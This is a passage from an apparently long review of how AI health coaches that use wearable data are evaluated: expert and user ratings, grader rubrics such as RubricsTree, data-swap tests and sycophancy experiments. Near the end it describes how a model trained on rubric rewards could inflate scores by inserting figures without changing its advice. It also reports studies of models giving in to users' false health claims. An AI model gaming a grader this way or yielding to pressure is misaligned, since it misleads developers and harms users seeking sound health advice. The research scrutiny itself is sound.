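The published fitness case concerns a man in his early forties who had slept less than three hours the night before. His resting heart rate had risen from 56 to 66 beats per minute in six days, and his heart rate variability was below its monthly average. PH-LLM gave him a readiness score of 2 out of 5 and recommended a rest day or light activity.

The advice is sensible, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. PH-LLM called his training load "relatively consistent over the past month" even though his workload ratio of 1.5 indicated a steep increase. It attributed the heart rate to stress, poor sleep or insufficient recovery and didn't mention a possible infection. The recommendation would have been much the same either way, but a man who is getting sick should also know not to resume training as soon as he has caught up on sleep.

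A language model had written the man's self-report, which described him as "a bit stressed and fatigued from the increased training load" and sore from running more on the treadmill. It didn't mention that he had slept for less than three hours, which a real person would probably bring up first. It also gave a cause for his fatigue, whereas real users often say only that they are tired. Invented reports like this one make the task easier in some ways and less realistic in others, and the ratings don't measure how PH-LLM would handle what people actually write.

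PH-LLM's response ended with a good question, "What happened to sleep last night?", but nobody was there to answer it. The right advice for that day depended on the answer, because the man might have been up with a sick child, or he might have slept well after his watch ran out of battery at half past three.

The experts who wrote the comparison answers couldn't ask such questions either, which they said made the task unlike their usual work with patients or athletes. So PH-LLM matched trainers who were writing reports about strangers from a table of numbers. Their texts are a reasonable standard for that kind of report, but are probably worse than the advice the same trainers would give after a ten-minute conversation. The experts' texts also contained mistakes. Other experts gave the sleep texts 4.75 out of 5, and made-up or misquoted details were about as common in the experts' answers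 as in the models'.

*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study at Google, fixed some of these problems. It compared two 12-week plans for each of 49 people. The same language model wrote both, but for one it also had forecasts of how changes in habits would affect the person's measurements. Five lifestyle coaches each judged all 49 pairs without knowing which plan was which, and preferred the plan written with forecasts 71% of the time.

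Choosing between two plans avoids the ceiling effect, because a rater can prefer one even if both deserve a 5. Every coach judged every pair, so the results can also be counted by case instead of by rating. In 43 of the 49 cases, most of the coaches preferred the plan with forecasts, far more than expected by chance. Clinicians rated safety separately, and those ratings were still near the maximum, with 99.2% of the plans with forecasts and 97.6% of the others within safe limits for exercise intensity.

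The study had no plans written by people, so it can't show how the model compares with a coach. The coaches judged which plan a person would be more likely to stick to, but nobody tried to follow either one. Some of the plans also handled too little sleep badly again, recommending more steps for people who were already active but slept too little.

A future study could keep most of the PH-LLM design but recruit people willing to be interviewed about their lives. Experts would first write their advice from the data alone, then interview each person and revise it. The size of the revisions would indicate how much the data leave out, and the revised advice would be a better standard for judging the models. The models could interview the same people, and raters could check whether the models asked the young man about his working hours.

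## Side-by-side ratings by users, coaches and physicians

In a side-by-side comparison, raters see two or more answers to the same request without knowing which system wrote each, then choose the best one or score them all. Choosing the best reduces the ceiling effect and lets strict and generous raters agree, because only the order of the answers matters.

The share of choices a system wins doesn't measure how much better it is, because a small difference that almost everyone notices can produce a high win rate. In Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), coaches chose the 12-week plans with forecasts 71% of the time. If coaches' opinions of any one plan varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, a plan would have to be only 0.24 points better on average to win that often. If the standard deviation were a full point, the plan would have to be 0.8 points better.

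The win rate also depends on the alternative. Three studies from 2026, all by teams at Google, used comparisons of this kind.

| What people rated | Raters | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coaching conversations (Xu and Heydari) | 31 users, 3 health experts | Same model, told to act as a helpful coach |
| Conversations with the full prototype (Xu and Heydari) | 45 users, 3 coaches | Two simpler systems on the same model |
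| Health summaries (Xu and Heydari) | 5 physicians | Same model without the added tools |
| 12-week plans (Lee and colleagues) | 5 coaches, 5 physicians | Same model without forecasts |
| Health summaries (Narayanswamy and colleagues) | 4 clinicians | Same model without predicted health conditions |

None of the comparisons included advice from a human professional or a rival company's product, so they only show whether an addition improved a system.

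### The users' ranking

Xu and Heydari's team tested its full three-part prototype against two simpler systems. One was a single agent modeled on PHIA. In the other, the three parts each answered the user separately and another model merged their answers. All three systems used Gemini 2 models and had the same data. Forty-five people talked with each system for up to 15 minutes, in varying order, and then ranked the three.

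Of the 45 users, 21 (46.7%) ranked the prototype first, 13 (28.9%) the merged answers and 11 (24.4%) the single agent. More than half therefore preferred one of the two simpler systems. If users had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, according to a chi-squared test.

Users' scores on individual questions give the prototype somewhat more support. It had the highest average on every question. Its lead over the single agent was statistically significant for personalized coaching, natural conversation, empowerment and overall quality. Its lead over the merged answers was significant only for data analysis.

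The ratings also leave out speed. In a separate measurement, the prototype took an average of 205 seconds to reply, and the single agent took 36. During the user study, the team added random delays and told participants to ignore the waiting time. This is a sensible way to compare answer quality, but a runner deciding before work whether to do intervals might prefer a slightly worse answer in half a minute.

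### Judging advice about someone else

Each of the 45 users played one of 50 characters instead of asking about their own data. Each character was based on the watch data, blood tests and questionnaires of a real participant in another Google study. The team worked with primary-care physicians to write a background story and health concerns for every character, and matched users with characters whose health resembled theirs. Users studied their character's data, story and goals before the conversations.

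This makes the requests more realistic, but a user playing a character lacks most of what a real user knows. If a coach tells a runner that late dinners are lowering their heart rate variability, a real runner knows whether they eat late, but someone playing the runner can only check the character's story. If the story doesn't mention dinner, the explanation will probably sound plausible. Invented details and generic tips are therefore more likely to pass as personalized advice.

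One participant praised the prototype for suggesting a change that was "simple to fit into my current lifestyle and evening routine," but the health data behind the suggestion belonged to someone else. The participant may have meant the character's routine or their own, and they hadn't tried the change in either case. Xu and Heydari's team acknowledges that matching can't remove this bias and recommends long-term studies in which people respond as themselves.

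The smaller coaching study came closer to that. Its 31 participants chose a scenario that suited their interests and gave the coach their background information in conversation. But it tested coaching more than the interpretation of sensor data.

In another experiment, 17 users compared answers to 50 health questions containing personal details, such as an age or a thyroid condition, again supplied by the researchers. Users preferred the answers from the prototype's medical part for personalization in 71.9% of comparisons. They judged 96.9% of its answers trustworthy, compared with 38.7% for the base model, although the two did about equally well on relevance and on using the data provided. Citations may explain much of the gap in trust, since users found the prototype's more credible in 76.9% of comparisons. Better sources are a good reason to trust general medical information, but they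 don't make an inference about one person more likely to be correct.

The largest part of the evaluation used simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the 50 characters in 150 conversations, and 20 laypeople and five experts rated the transcripts. This took 770 of the 1,350 hours of human effort that the team reports for the whole project. The results resembled those with live users, but they deserve less weight because simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in Bean and colleagues' trial.

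### Why experts had a stronger preference

Three professional coaches, two in fitness and one in sleep, read the 45 users' conversations with all three systems. They were much more certain that the prototype was best.

| Ranked first overall | Users | Coaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prototype | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| Merged answers from three parts | 28.9% | 20.7% |
| Single agent | 24.4% | 12.6% |

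The coaches' percentages come from 135 rankings, three for each user. The team analyzed the scores on individual questions with a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between conversations, but it used simpler tests for the rankings that don't account for three coaches judging the same conversations. The main result still holds, because a two-thirds share would be far above chance even if each user's conversations counted only once.

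According to Xu and Heydari's team, the coaches identified differences that users didn't immediately notice but that matter for safe and effective guidance. One coach praised the prototype for using motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, and for setting good SMART goals (specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound). A user can enjoy a conversation without noticing that it ended with "try to sleep more" instead of a bedtime and a date to review it. Another coach liked how the prototype combined Fitbit data and lab results into an account of the person's starting point.

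Users rated their experience, while the coaches judged whether the data analysis was correct, the health advice valid and the coaching method properly applied. This difference in questions probably explains some of the gap in ratings, rather than the coaches being better at spotting problems. The coaches were also limited in how well they could judge medical validity, since their backgrounds were in coaching and digital health.

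The coaching study tested a coach with one component that determined when there was enough information to give advice and another that ended the conversation. In pilot tests, a coach that used a single prompt had tended to give advice too early or to keep asking questions without ever giving any. Experts preferred the new coach to the base model on all six qualities, whereas users preferred it on five, with win rates between 61% and 71%, and only their preference for its active listening was statistically significant.

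Users and experts differed most on empowerment, which includes guiding people toward their own solutions. Experts preferred the new coach in 69.9% of comparisons, while users preferred it in 48.4% (15 of 31). Experts may see a question such as "What has worked for you before?" as good technique, while users who came for an answer may find it a delay. Neither study followed people long enough to find out whether such questions lead them to change more, which would support the experts' preference.

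The experts' ratings look more certain than they are, partly because three experts judged the same 31 pairs of conversations, giving 93 choices. Their lowest win rate, 64.5%, would be clearly above chance if all 93 choices were independent, but the same rate over 31 choices, or 20 wins, would not be. The experts also weren't independent of the design, since they came from a group of 11 specialists whose interviews had defined the six qualities, and the team's health experts had written part of the rubric. Their ratings are good evidence that the team built the coach the specialists had described, but weaker evidence that people do better with it.

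Both groups rated the new coach below the base model on measuring progress, and the team changed this part of the coach before building the full prototype. Finding such faults may be one of the most practical uses of these studies, because the raters don't have to agree on which system is best.

All the systems that people rated were built on Gemini 2 models. The team also tried parts of its design with GPT and Claude models, but only on analysis plans, code, exam questions and diagnoses. Newer models might ask better questions without the extra components, which would shrink the prototype's lead.

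### Why coaches liked plans with forecasts

Lee and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write both plans for each person, and they took unusual care to control the style. In a pilot, the ordinary prompt had produced dry lists while the prompt with forecasts produced warm, narrative coaching, so raters might have preferred the forecast-based plans simply for their warmth. The final prompts required the same tone, the same four sections and 500 to 700 words.

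The coaches chose the plan with forecasts in 175 of 245 comparisons. The reported *p*-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ was calculated as if these comparisons were independent, although they come from five coaches who each judged the same 49 cases. The repeated use of each case probably had little effect on the *p*-value. If every choice had an independent 71.4% chance of favoring the plan with forecasts, a majority of the five coaches would choose that plan in about 42 cases, and a majority actually chose it in 43.

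The number of coaches is a bigger limitation. All five leaned toward the forecasts, but if coaches in general were equally likely to lean either way, five would all lean the same way one time in 16. The study therefore gives strong evidence about these coaches' preferences but less about other coaches' preferences.

Ratings of each plan suggest what the coaches liked.

| Coaches' rating | With forecasts | Without forecasts |
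| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrasts changing habits with carrying on as before | 73.5% | 5.7% |
| Gives a compelling reason to change, without fear or shame | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| Conveys control over future health | 97.1% | 59.4% |
| Realistic and not overwhelming | 98.8% | 82.9% |
| Highly tailored to the person's data | 54.3% | 51.8% |
| Easy to understand | 84.9% | 89.8% |

The largest gaps match differences between the two prompts. The prompt with forecasts included instructions to contrast two futures and offer two or three paths, so the person could choose sleep, movement or both. The ordinary prompt called for a single plan and had no instruction to contrast futures. The coaches may have been responding to the choice of paths and the comparison of futures, which a model could write without forecasts. A fairer comparison prompt would have had the same instructions but no forecasts.

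Coaches saw almost no difference in how well the plans fit the person's data, but physicians rated 72.2% of the plans with forecasts as highly tailored, compared with 52.2% of those without. Lee and colleagues explain that physicians looked for a match with the person's health risks, whereas coaches also considered work schedules, caring for relatives and access to places to exercise, information that neither plan had.

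The forecasts are also less informative than they sound. They predict a "health age," which the team calculates from steps, sleep, resting heart rate and active minutes. Below 9,000 steps a day, each additional 1,000 steps lowers health age by 0.6 or 1.3 years, depending on the version of the formula. Someone who follows advice to walk more therefore gets a lower health age by definition, before anything in their body has changed. The rest of the forecast comes from a model trained on ordinary Fitbit use. People who walk more may also eat differently or have less stressful jobs, so the model can't establish how much walking would help a particular person, as the team acknowledges.

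Physicians judged the changes described in the plans with forecasts to be biologically plausible within 12 weeks in 86.1% of ratings, slightly more often than for the other plans. They still judged the preferred kind of plan implausible in about one rating in seven. The results are most worrying for the people at highest risk, who were inactive, overweight and short of sleep. Coaches preferred the forecasts more often for this group than for any other, in 80% of choices. But physicians found these plans plausible in 76% of ratings, compared with 82% for the plans without forecasts, and objected that some of them predicted a health age four or five years lower within three months. The difference in plausibility is only three ratings out of 50, but an exaggerated forecast can still make a plan more persuasive to a coach, and perhaps to the person reading it.

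### Facts that raters can't check

A May 2026 study of SensorFM, the model trained on more than a trillion minutes of recordings, is a sharper test of whether experts notice wrong facts. Narayanswamy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write three health summaries for each of 31 real people. All three used demographic facts and daily watch metrics. One added SensorFM's predictions about conditions such as high blood pressure, and another added the person's actual results. Four clinicians, who didn't know which summary was which, scored every summary on five items, including relevance, personalization and potential harm.

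Summaries with predictions scored significantly higher on all five items than those with only the watch metrics, but the study's 1,860 ratings overstate the amount of evidence. The team used a signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and adds up the ranks. With *n* pairs, the sum can't exceed *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Four clinicians rating summaries for 31 people gives 124 pairs of summaries and a maximum sum of 7,750, but the reported sum is 10,110. The team must therefore have counted ratings of the same summary on different items as separate pairs. The advantage is probably real, since it appears on every item, but the *p*-values are too small.

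The summaries with predictions also scored about as high as those with the true results, although the predictions were probably far from perfect. Lee and colleagues tested SensorFM's features on participants in a Google health study and found AUROCs of 0.64 for diabetes, 0.61 for high blood lipids and 0.75 for high blood pressure. The predictions in the clinicians' study may have been more accurate, because the two teams trained their final prediction models differently. But if their accuracy was close to these levels, many people would get a wrong prediction, so the clinicians probably couldn't tell which predictions were wrong.

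Suppose a summary tells someone with normal blood pressure that they probably have hypertension and should eat less salt and see a doctor. Raters can score the advice highly for relevance and personalization because it follows from the prediction, even though it would worry the person for no reason. A missed case could be worse, because raters would find nothing to object to in a summary that doesn't mention blood pressure.

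### Better than the alternative

Raters can prefer one answer to another even when both are unsafe or wrong. The health summaries in Xu and Heydari's study are the clearest example, because the physicians compared two summaries and also judged the potential harm of the prototype's summary. The summaries drew on watch data, lab reports and questionnaires from 30 people.

| Physicians' rating | Prototype | Base model |
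| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically significant | 96.4% | 73.8% |
| Comprehensive | 96.4% | 64.2% |
| Connects different kinds of data | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| Credible citations | 77.6% | 42.7% |
| Useful or very useful overall | 65% | 30% |

In direct comparisons, the physicians preferred the prototype's summaries 93.3% of the time for comprehensiveness and 82.4% for trustworthiness. Yet they rated 15% of its summaries mildly harmful and 2% moderately to severely harmful. About a third fell below the top two ratings for usefulness.

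If all five physicians rated the harm of all 30 summaries, 2% is only about three ratings, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 6%. The main article gives no harm ratings for the base model, so it isn't clear whether the preferred summaries were also safer. They might not be, because a more comprehensive summary contains more claims about a person, any of which could be wrong.

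A forced choice between two answers can't show that both are bad. If a feverish runner asks two coaches about today's intervals and both recommend going ahead, the answer that explains the warm-up better will win. A forced choice would also have recorded only a win for GPT-4o's sleep advice for athletes, the best in the 2025 study, although raters scored it neutral or worse on five of 13 criteria.

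## Tests of the rubrics and of personalization

A score for advice is useful only if advice that is wrong for the person would score lower. Researchers can't tell this from high ratings alone, but they can test it by spoiling some answers on purpose, for example by giving the coach false data, and checking whether the score drops. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google ran such experiments on RubricsTree, an automatic grader they built for personal health advice.

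### How RubricsTree scores an answer

RubricsTree has more than 100 yes-or-no rubric items, such as whether a reply mentions the user's high cholesterol. One physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed the items while reviewing about 4,000 questions from real users. The group arranged them in a tree, with broad abilities such as medical skill at the top, narrower topics below and the items at the ends of the branches.

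To grade a reply, a language model starts at the top of the tree and follows only the branches relevant to the user's question. It scores the reply 1 or 0 on each item it reaches, with a one-sentence reason for each score. Its instructions are to assume that every reply contains a dangerous omission and to give no credit for a disclaimer alone.

Software then combines the marks. The whole tree has a weight of 1, which is divided equally at every fork. If the path to an item passes through forks with *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ branches, the item's weight is

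*w* = 1/*n*₁ × 1/*n*₂ × 1/*n*₃

The score is the weight of the items the reply passed as a share of the weight of all the items selected for that question:

score = Σ *wf* / Σ *w*

where *f* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Equal division spares the team from choosing weights by hand, but it makes an item's weight depend on how many neighbors it has and not on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose medical skill splits into three topics, and a runner with a fever asks whether to do today's intervals. (The numbers are invented.)

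| Topic | Items in the tree | Weight of each item | Items selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 2 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 3/18 | 2 |
| Communication | 3 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18 | 3 |
| Safety | 6 | 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 | 3 |

The selected items have a total weight of 15/18. One coach recommends the intervals and fails only the item about exercising with a fever, which leaves 14/18 and a score of 93%. Another coach tells the runner to rest but uses a term the runner won't understand. This fails a communication item and leaves 13/18, for a score of 87%, so the dangerous reply scores higher. Splitting safety into twelve items instead of six would make this worse, because each safety item would count half as much.

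A separate pass-or-fail safety check, like the one Lee and colleagues used for their 12-week plans, would prevent this, but it would cover only the dangers that someone thought to include.

An item also has no effect on the score if the model doesn't select it. The model selected 69% of the items that experts chose from scratch. If the item about fever were among the 31% it missed, the first coach would get 100%. The figure rose to 90% when experts reviewed the model's selection instead of making their own, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation that the selection works. But 69% is probably the better estimate, because people who review a finished list tend to accept what is on it.

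### Agreement with experts

Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an earlier Google grader that scores replies on broad principles. Six experts, including one physician, provided the reference ratings.

| Agreement with the experts | Earlier grader | RubricsTree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICC, all questions | 0.291 | 0.876 |
| Kappa, all questions | 0.431 | 0.787 |
| Kappa, questions about health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
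| Kappa, advice and action plans | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Kappa, symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
| Kappa, medical explanations | 0.304 | 0.657 |

This is a large improvement, probably because the questions are narrow. Two people can easily agree on whether a reply mentions high cholesterol, but they may disagree about whether it is good advice. In *Assessment of Recommendations Provided to Athletes Regarding Sleep Education*, agreement among experienced raters was only 0.18 to 0.30. However, the RubricsTree result is somewhat less independent than it looks, because the physician who led the writing of the items also seems to have been one of the six experts.

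Developers of other wearable coaches have also checked their automatic graders against people. Cosentino and colleagues trained a small Gemini model on experts' ratings of 50 fitness and 50 sleep case studies, so that they could compare versions of PH-LLM without asking experts to rate each one. On ratings not used in training, the best graders reached a rank correlation with the experts of 0.31 in fitness and 0.37 in sleep, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Without this training, the model had reached 0.21 and 0.24.

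The team still calls its graders strong proxies for experts. The experts agreed with each other about as weakly as the graders agreed with them, and on average the graders ranked the human experts, PH-LLM and the base model in a similar order to the experts. The graders are good enough for choosing between versions of a model, since random errors largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a correlation of 0.37 is far too weak for judging the advice given to one user.

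The best graders had trained on the ratings of the expert whose scores varied most, although the differences from other graders were not statistically significant. If the differences are real, the ceiling effect would explain them, because a grader trained on an expert who rates nearly everything 5 mostly learns to give 5s.

Xu and Heydari's team had a more reliable grader for its narrower task of scoring analysis plans. The ten data scientists who rated plans agreed with each other on 80.2% of the rubric items, and the grader's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.838 with theirs on a test set of 96 ratings. This agreement supports the overall result for the plans. It gives weaker support to the prototype's biggest gain, in checking for missing data, because the main article doesn't report how well the grader agreed with people on that part of the rubric. The rated plans also came from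 several Gemini models and GPT-4o, and agreement on those may not carry over to the prototype's more structured plans. The team warns that formatting and length can affect the scores such graders give.

Overall agreement can also hide missed errors, because most replies have no errors. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested automatic graders on 252 replies from AI coaches to simulated patients. Llama 3.3 matched human judgments on 79% of the replies but caught only 40% of the errors. GPT-5.1 matched them on 82% and caught 55%.

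A grader that matched the experts perfectly would also miss the same errors they miss. Suppose 15 of 100 replies treat one bad night of sleep as a trend, and neither the experts nor the grader marks this as an error. These 15 replies count as agreement and make the grader look more reliable. To find such errors, researchers need replies whose faults they know in advance.

### Corrupting the instructions and the data

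Zhang and colleagues created such answers by damaging the information given to a health assistant. For 532 questions from real users, they compared the scores of normal replies with the scores of replies written under four kinds of damage. The detection rate is the share of cases in which the reply based on damaged information scored lower. The ranges in the table cover four types of question.

| Damage | Earlier grader | RubricsTree |
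| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed important instructions, such as a doctor's restrictions | 40–69% | 63–76% |
| Removed user data | 23–36% | 67–89% |
| Added unsafe instructions | 56–71% | 94–97% |
| Replaced user data with false but plausible values | 49–58% | 97–100% |

A grader that gave random scores would rate the damaged version lower about half the time, so the earlier grader was hardly better than chance at detecting false data. It did even worse when data were missing. On average, it scored replies written without important user data 12% to 15% higher, perhaps because they contained fewer specific claims to criticize. A company that relied on this grader could have removed the personal data from its coach and concluded that the coach had improved.

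RubricsTree did much better, but removing instructions lowered the average score for advice and action plans by only 1.1%. If a cardiologist had told someone to keep their heart rate below 120 and the coach never received that instruction, its plan could be dangerous and still score almost as high.

The near-perfect detection of false data also shows only that RubricsTree can detect when a reply doesn't match the record, not when the record itself is wrong. A grader can recognize a plausible but false sleep duration only by comparing it with the true one, which the researchers had because they made the change themselves. In a product, a grader has only the watch's record, so it would miss any sensor error in it.

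False data lowered the score for advice by 69% on average, while missing data lowered it by only 13%. It is reasonable to penalize a false statement more than an omission, but advice written without important information about the user still kept about 87% of its score, so most of the score doesn't depend on that information.

### When the rubric becomes a reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them using the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Weaknesses in the rubric can therefore lead the model to produce answers that score well but don't help the user.

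Zhang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models with RubricsTree scores as the reward. The models' scores on part of OpenAI's HealthBench rose by 40% to 67% relative to their starting scores. They also gave eight larger Gemini and GPT-5.4 models the rubric items in advance, or had them revise a draft after seeing which items it failed. With the revisions, scores on a harder part of HealthBench rose by 19% to 66%.

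These gains are encouraging because other physicians wrote the HealthBench items, so the models can't simply have learned the quirks of RubricsTree. But the same paper's benchmark comparison lists HealthBench as not covering personalization over time, so the gains don't show that the models got better at using a person's watch data.

Some of the improvement may also come from answers that mention more details. Under the revision instructions, the models had to insert whatever was missing and delete only statements the grader had marked as wrong or unsafe. The instructions for selecting items suggest about five to eight key measurements per question. A coach trained this way could raise its score by adding the runner's resting heart rate, sleep duration and step count to its reply without changing its recommendation.

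The uneven penalties could push a model toward general advice, because leaving out an uncertain figure risks a smaller penalty than including it. Leaving out an unreliable deep sleep reading is sensible, but a model could learn to avoid personal data altogether with little loss in score. Developers can check for this by keeping some items out of training and having people compare the model's answers to them from before and after training.

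### Advice that only looks personal

PH-LLM's published answer for the man in his early twenties with irregular bedtimes is an example of spurious personalization. Of the 20 bullet points in its recommendations, five describe his data, such as four naps averaging 129.25 minutes, and three more give advice that plausibly follows from the data, such as napping less. The other twelve, which include tips about caffeine, sunlight and relaxation, would suit almost anyone who sleeps badly.

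One of those tips is about waking up in the middle of the night and being unable to fall back asleep. Yet earlier in the same answer, PH-LLM had written that he was awake for only about 10 minutes a night after first falling asleep, and that staying asleep was not a significant problem. Another tip is to keep the bedroom "dark, quiet, and cool", which PH-LLM also recommended, in the same words, to the man in his forties who had slept for less than three hours.

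None of this is bad advice, and a coach can suggest the same remedy to many users. But placing standard tips under precise personal figures makes them look like conclusions from the data. The instructions for Cosentino and colleagues' automatic grader set a better standard: a recommendation doesn't have to quote data, but the interpretation that justifies it should be present.

A chatbot can also quote a correct number that adds nothing to its advice. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) describes HealthGuru, a chatbot that gives sleep advice based on wearable data. Three experts reviewed 12 of its conversations and found that it retrieved and analyzed the data accurately. But one wanted it to explain what a heart rate variability of 64 meant for the person's sleep, and another found some conclusions less convincing because they rested on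 a single data point.

Chance patterns are harder to recognize because they are specific to the person. If the runner happened to sleep better this month after days with more steps, a coach that reports the link will pass any rubric item that checks whether the advice uses the person's own data. A test of personalization therefore also has to check whether the pattern recurs in later data.

Invented details, such as the "current work schedule" that PH-LLM attributed to the young man, are easier to prevent. Tan and colleagues built two kinds of checks into the process that generated training examples for their small sleep model. Software compared the figures in each draft with the person's record, and drafts could mention details missing from the record only as possibilities, such as "if you work shifts".

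Their other check was whether the advice followed from the evidence. One model selected cards from a bank of 22 short summaries of sleep research, and another wrote advice based on them. A third model, which wasn't given the selection, inferred from the advice which cards it required. The team kept an example only if the two selections matched exactly. This is stricter than checking the figures, since advice that didn't use the selected evidence would fail even if every number were right. But it doesn't test whether the evidence fits the real cause of the person's problem.

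Users are unlikely to notice most of these faults. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then handed them all the same profile, telling each student it was their own. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. This readiness to accept general statements as personal is called the Barnum effect.

Wearable data could strengthen the effect, because a coach can begin with a true and specific fact, as in "Your heart rate variability fell to 38 last night. You've been asking a lot of yourself lately, and your body would benefit from some recovery." The second sentence would seem true to most people on most days, and the accurate number makes it more believable. The user in Xu and Heydari's study who praised a suggestion based on someone else's data may have experienced this effect, so users' impressions of personalization need checking.

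Expert rubrics can have the same weakness. The clinicians in Narayanswamy and colleagues' study gave a summary 2 out of 5 for personalization if its statistics "could easily apply to a wide population". That test is useful, but the top score was for a narrative that "feels uniquely generated for this specific individual", and the Barnum effect means that generic text can also produce that feeling. The same rubric has a more objective item, on which a summary gets full marks only if verified data justify every recommended action.

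### Swapping one person's data for another's

A data-swap test measures personalization without relying on anyone's impression of it. The researcher replaces the user's record with a stranger's and checks whether the advice or its score changes. Published tests that swap two real people's records are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting false values, but a grader can detect those by comparing numbers, even if the numbers didn't influence the advice.

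Lee and colleagues' comparison of 12-week plans shows why it would be useful to swap in a stranger's data. They call the plans without forecasts "generic", but a model wrote both kinds from the person's own wearable history. Coaches rated about half of each kind as highly tailored. Without a third plan based on a stranger's history, it is impossible to know how much the person's own data contributed to those ratings.

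One version of the test changes only the record that raters see alongside the advice. Suppose a researcher has 200 replies, each written for a different person. Raters see half of the replies next to the right person's record and half next to a stranger's, without knowing that any records have been swapped. The results might look like this.

| Rubric item | Passes with the right data | Passes with a stranger's data | Difference |
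| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The advice is tailored to this person | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| The reply states last night's sleep correctly | 96% | 8% | 88 points |
| The recommendation suits this person's past two weeks | 85% | 40% | 45 points |

Although 90% of the replies pass for the right person, 84% also pass for the wrong person, so only 6 points reflect the person's data. Someone who reported only the first result would probably describe the advice as 90% personalized. Even the 6-point difference is uncertain, because with 100 replies in each group its margin of error is about 9 points. Reducing the margin to 6 points would require about 240 replies in each group.

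The item about last night's sleep distinguishes the right person from a stranger very well, but a coach can pass it by copying one number. The item about the past two weeks is the most useful of the three because it concerns the recommendation itself. If raters never see the record, as in Tan and colleagues' first round of ratings, scores on every item would differ between the right person and a stranger only by chance.

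In another version of the test, the coach receives a stranger's data. The researcher asks the same question with the person's own record and with the stranger's, removes all the figures from the two replies, and has raters judge whether the recommendations differ. Language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so the researcher also has to ask the question twice with the same record. If the recommendation changes in 30% of those repeats and in 35% of the swaps, the person's data account for only about 5 percentage points of the 35%.

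The test is most informative when experts would give the person and the stranger different advice, such as when one naps because their nights are too short and the other can't fall asleep at night because they nap. Two runners who both sleep six hours because they go to bed late should probably get similar advice, and a coach that gives it hasn't failed. Researchers could also change a single fact, such as whether the runner has a fever, and check that the advice changes. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the brand of the watch, should usually not change the advice if the measurements are equally reliable.

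Advice that passes a swap test depends on the person's data, but it can still be wrong. For example, a coach that told everyone with unusually low heart rate variability to train harder would pass easily.

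## Experiments on agreement with the user's goals

Besides running data-swap tests, which change the data but keep the question, researchers can change the user's goal while keeping the data fixed. The advice may then change, because people are entitled to their own goals, but the interpretation of the data should stay the same.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as validating a claim that calls for correction. Agreeing with a valid claim or a genuine preference doesn't count. People who use a wearable coach often express a preference and a claim together, as in "I want to run this race, so my heart rate must be fine." The coach can support the wish to race, but that wish has no bearing on whether the claim about heart rate is true.

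| Goal and data | What the goal can't change | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race in three weeks; resting heart rate has risen for ten days and one shin hurts more after each run | The signs of overload | Cycling instead of running, or a shorter race |
| Wedding in a month; a smart scale shows 7 kg lost in four weeks, and the user wants to go faster | The loss is well above the usual guidance of half a kilo to a kilo a week | Other ways to prepare for the wedding, but not a stricter diet |
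| Five hours of sleep by choice to finish a thesis; the user dozes off in the afternoon | Five hours is too little for nearly all adults, and apparently for this one | Naps, an end date, no driving when drowsy |

The student with the thesis may reasonably decide that a bad month is worth it, and a coach can help make it less bad. But the coach would be sycophantic if it told them that their high share of deep sleep shows they need less sleep than other people. Short nights tend to raise that share in anyone.

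The distortion can be harder to see in the case of the injured runner. Li and colleagues' MoveBench gives a reply no points if at least two of three judges flag a serious violation, such as "Push through the joint pain." A sycophantic coach would be more likely to call the pain ordinary soreness, and the advice to keep running would then look safe to anyone who accepted that description.

The user's choice should count least when the goal is rapid weight loss, because that goal may be a symptom of an eating disorder. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer for Whom?* that people with eating disorders may experience food restriction as progress toward a personal goal rather than as illness.

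### Pressure after a correct answer

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. The models adopted a false claim in 2.5% of trials when the user included it in the question, and in 7.0% when the user used it to contradict the model's correct answer. The latter rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a DeepSeek model.

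After answering, the models gave in to the user 8.7% of the time when the user simply insisted, but only 5.7% of the time when the user cited several invented sources. A runner who wants to train is also likely to simply insist. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate of giving in after a follow-up only from 7.8% to 6.3%. An AI coach may therefore still give in to the runner even when it has correctly calculated metrics.

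Interpreting a week of watch data involves more uncertainty than answering a factual question, so it is closer to diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. In each conversation, a simulated patient repeated a wrong belief about the diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the patient's belief became the model's leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct answer. The two best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had rates of 10.7% and 15.7% for these close beliefs.

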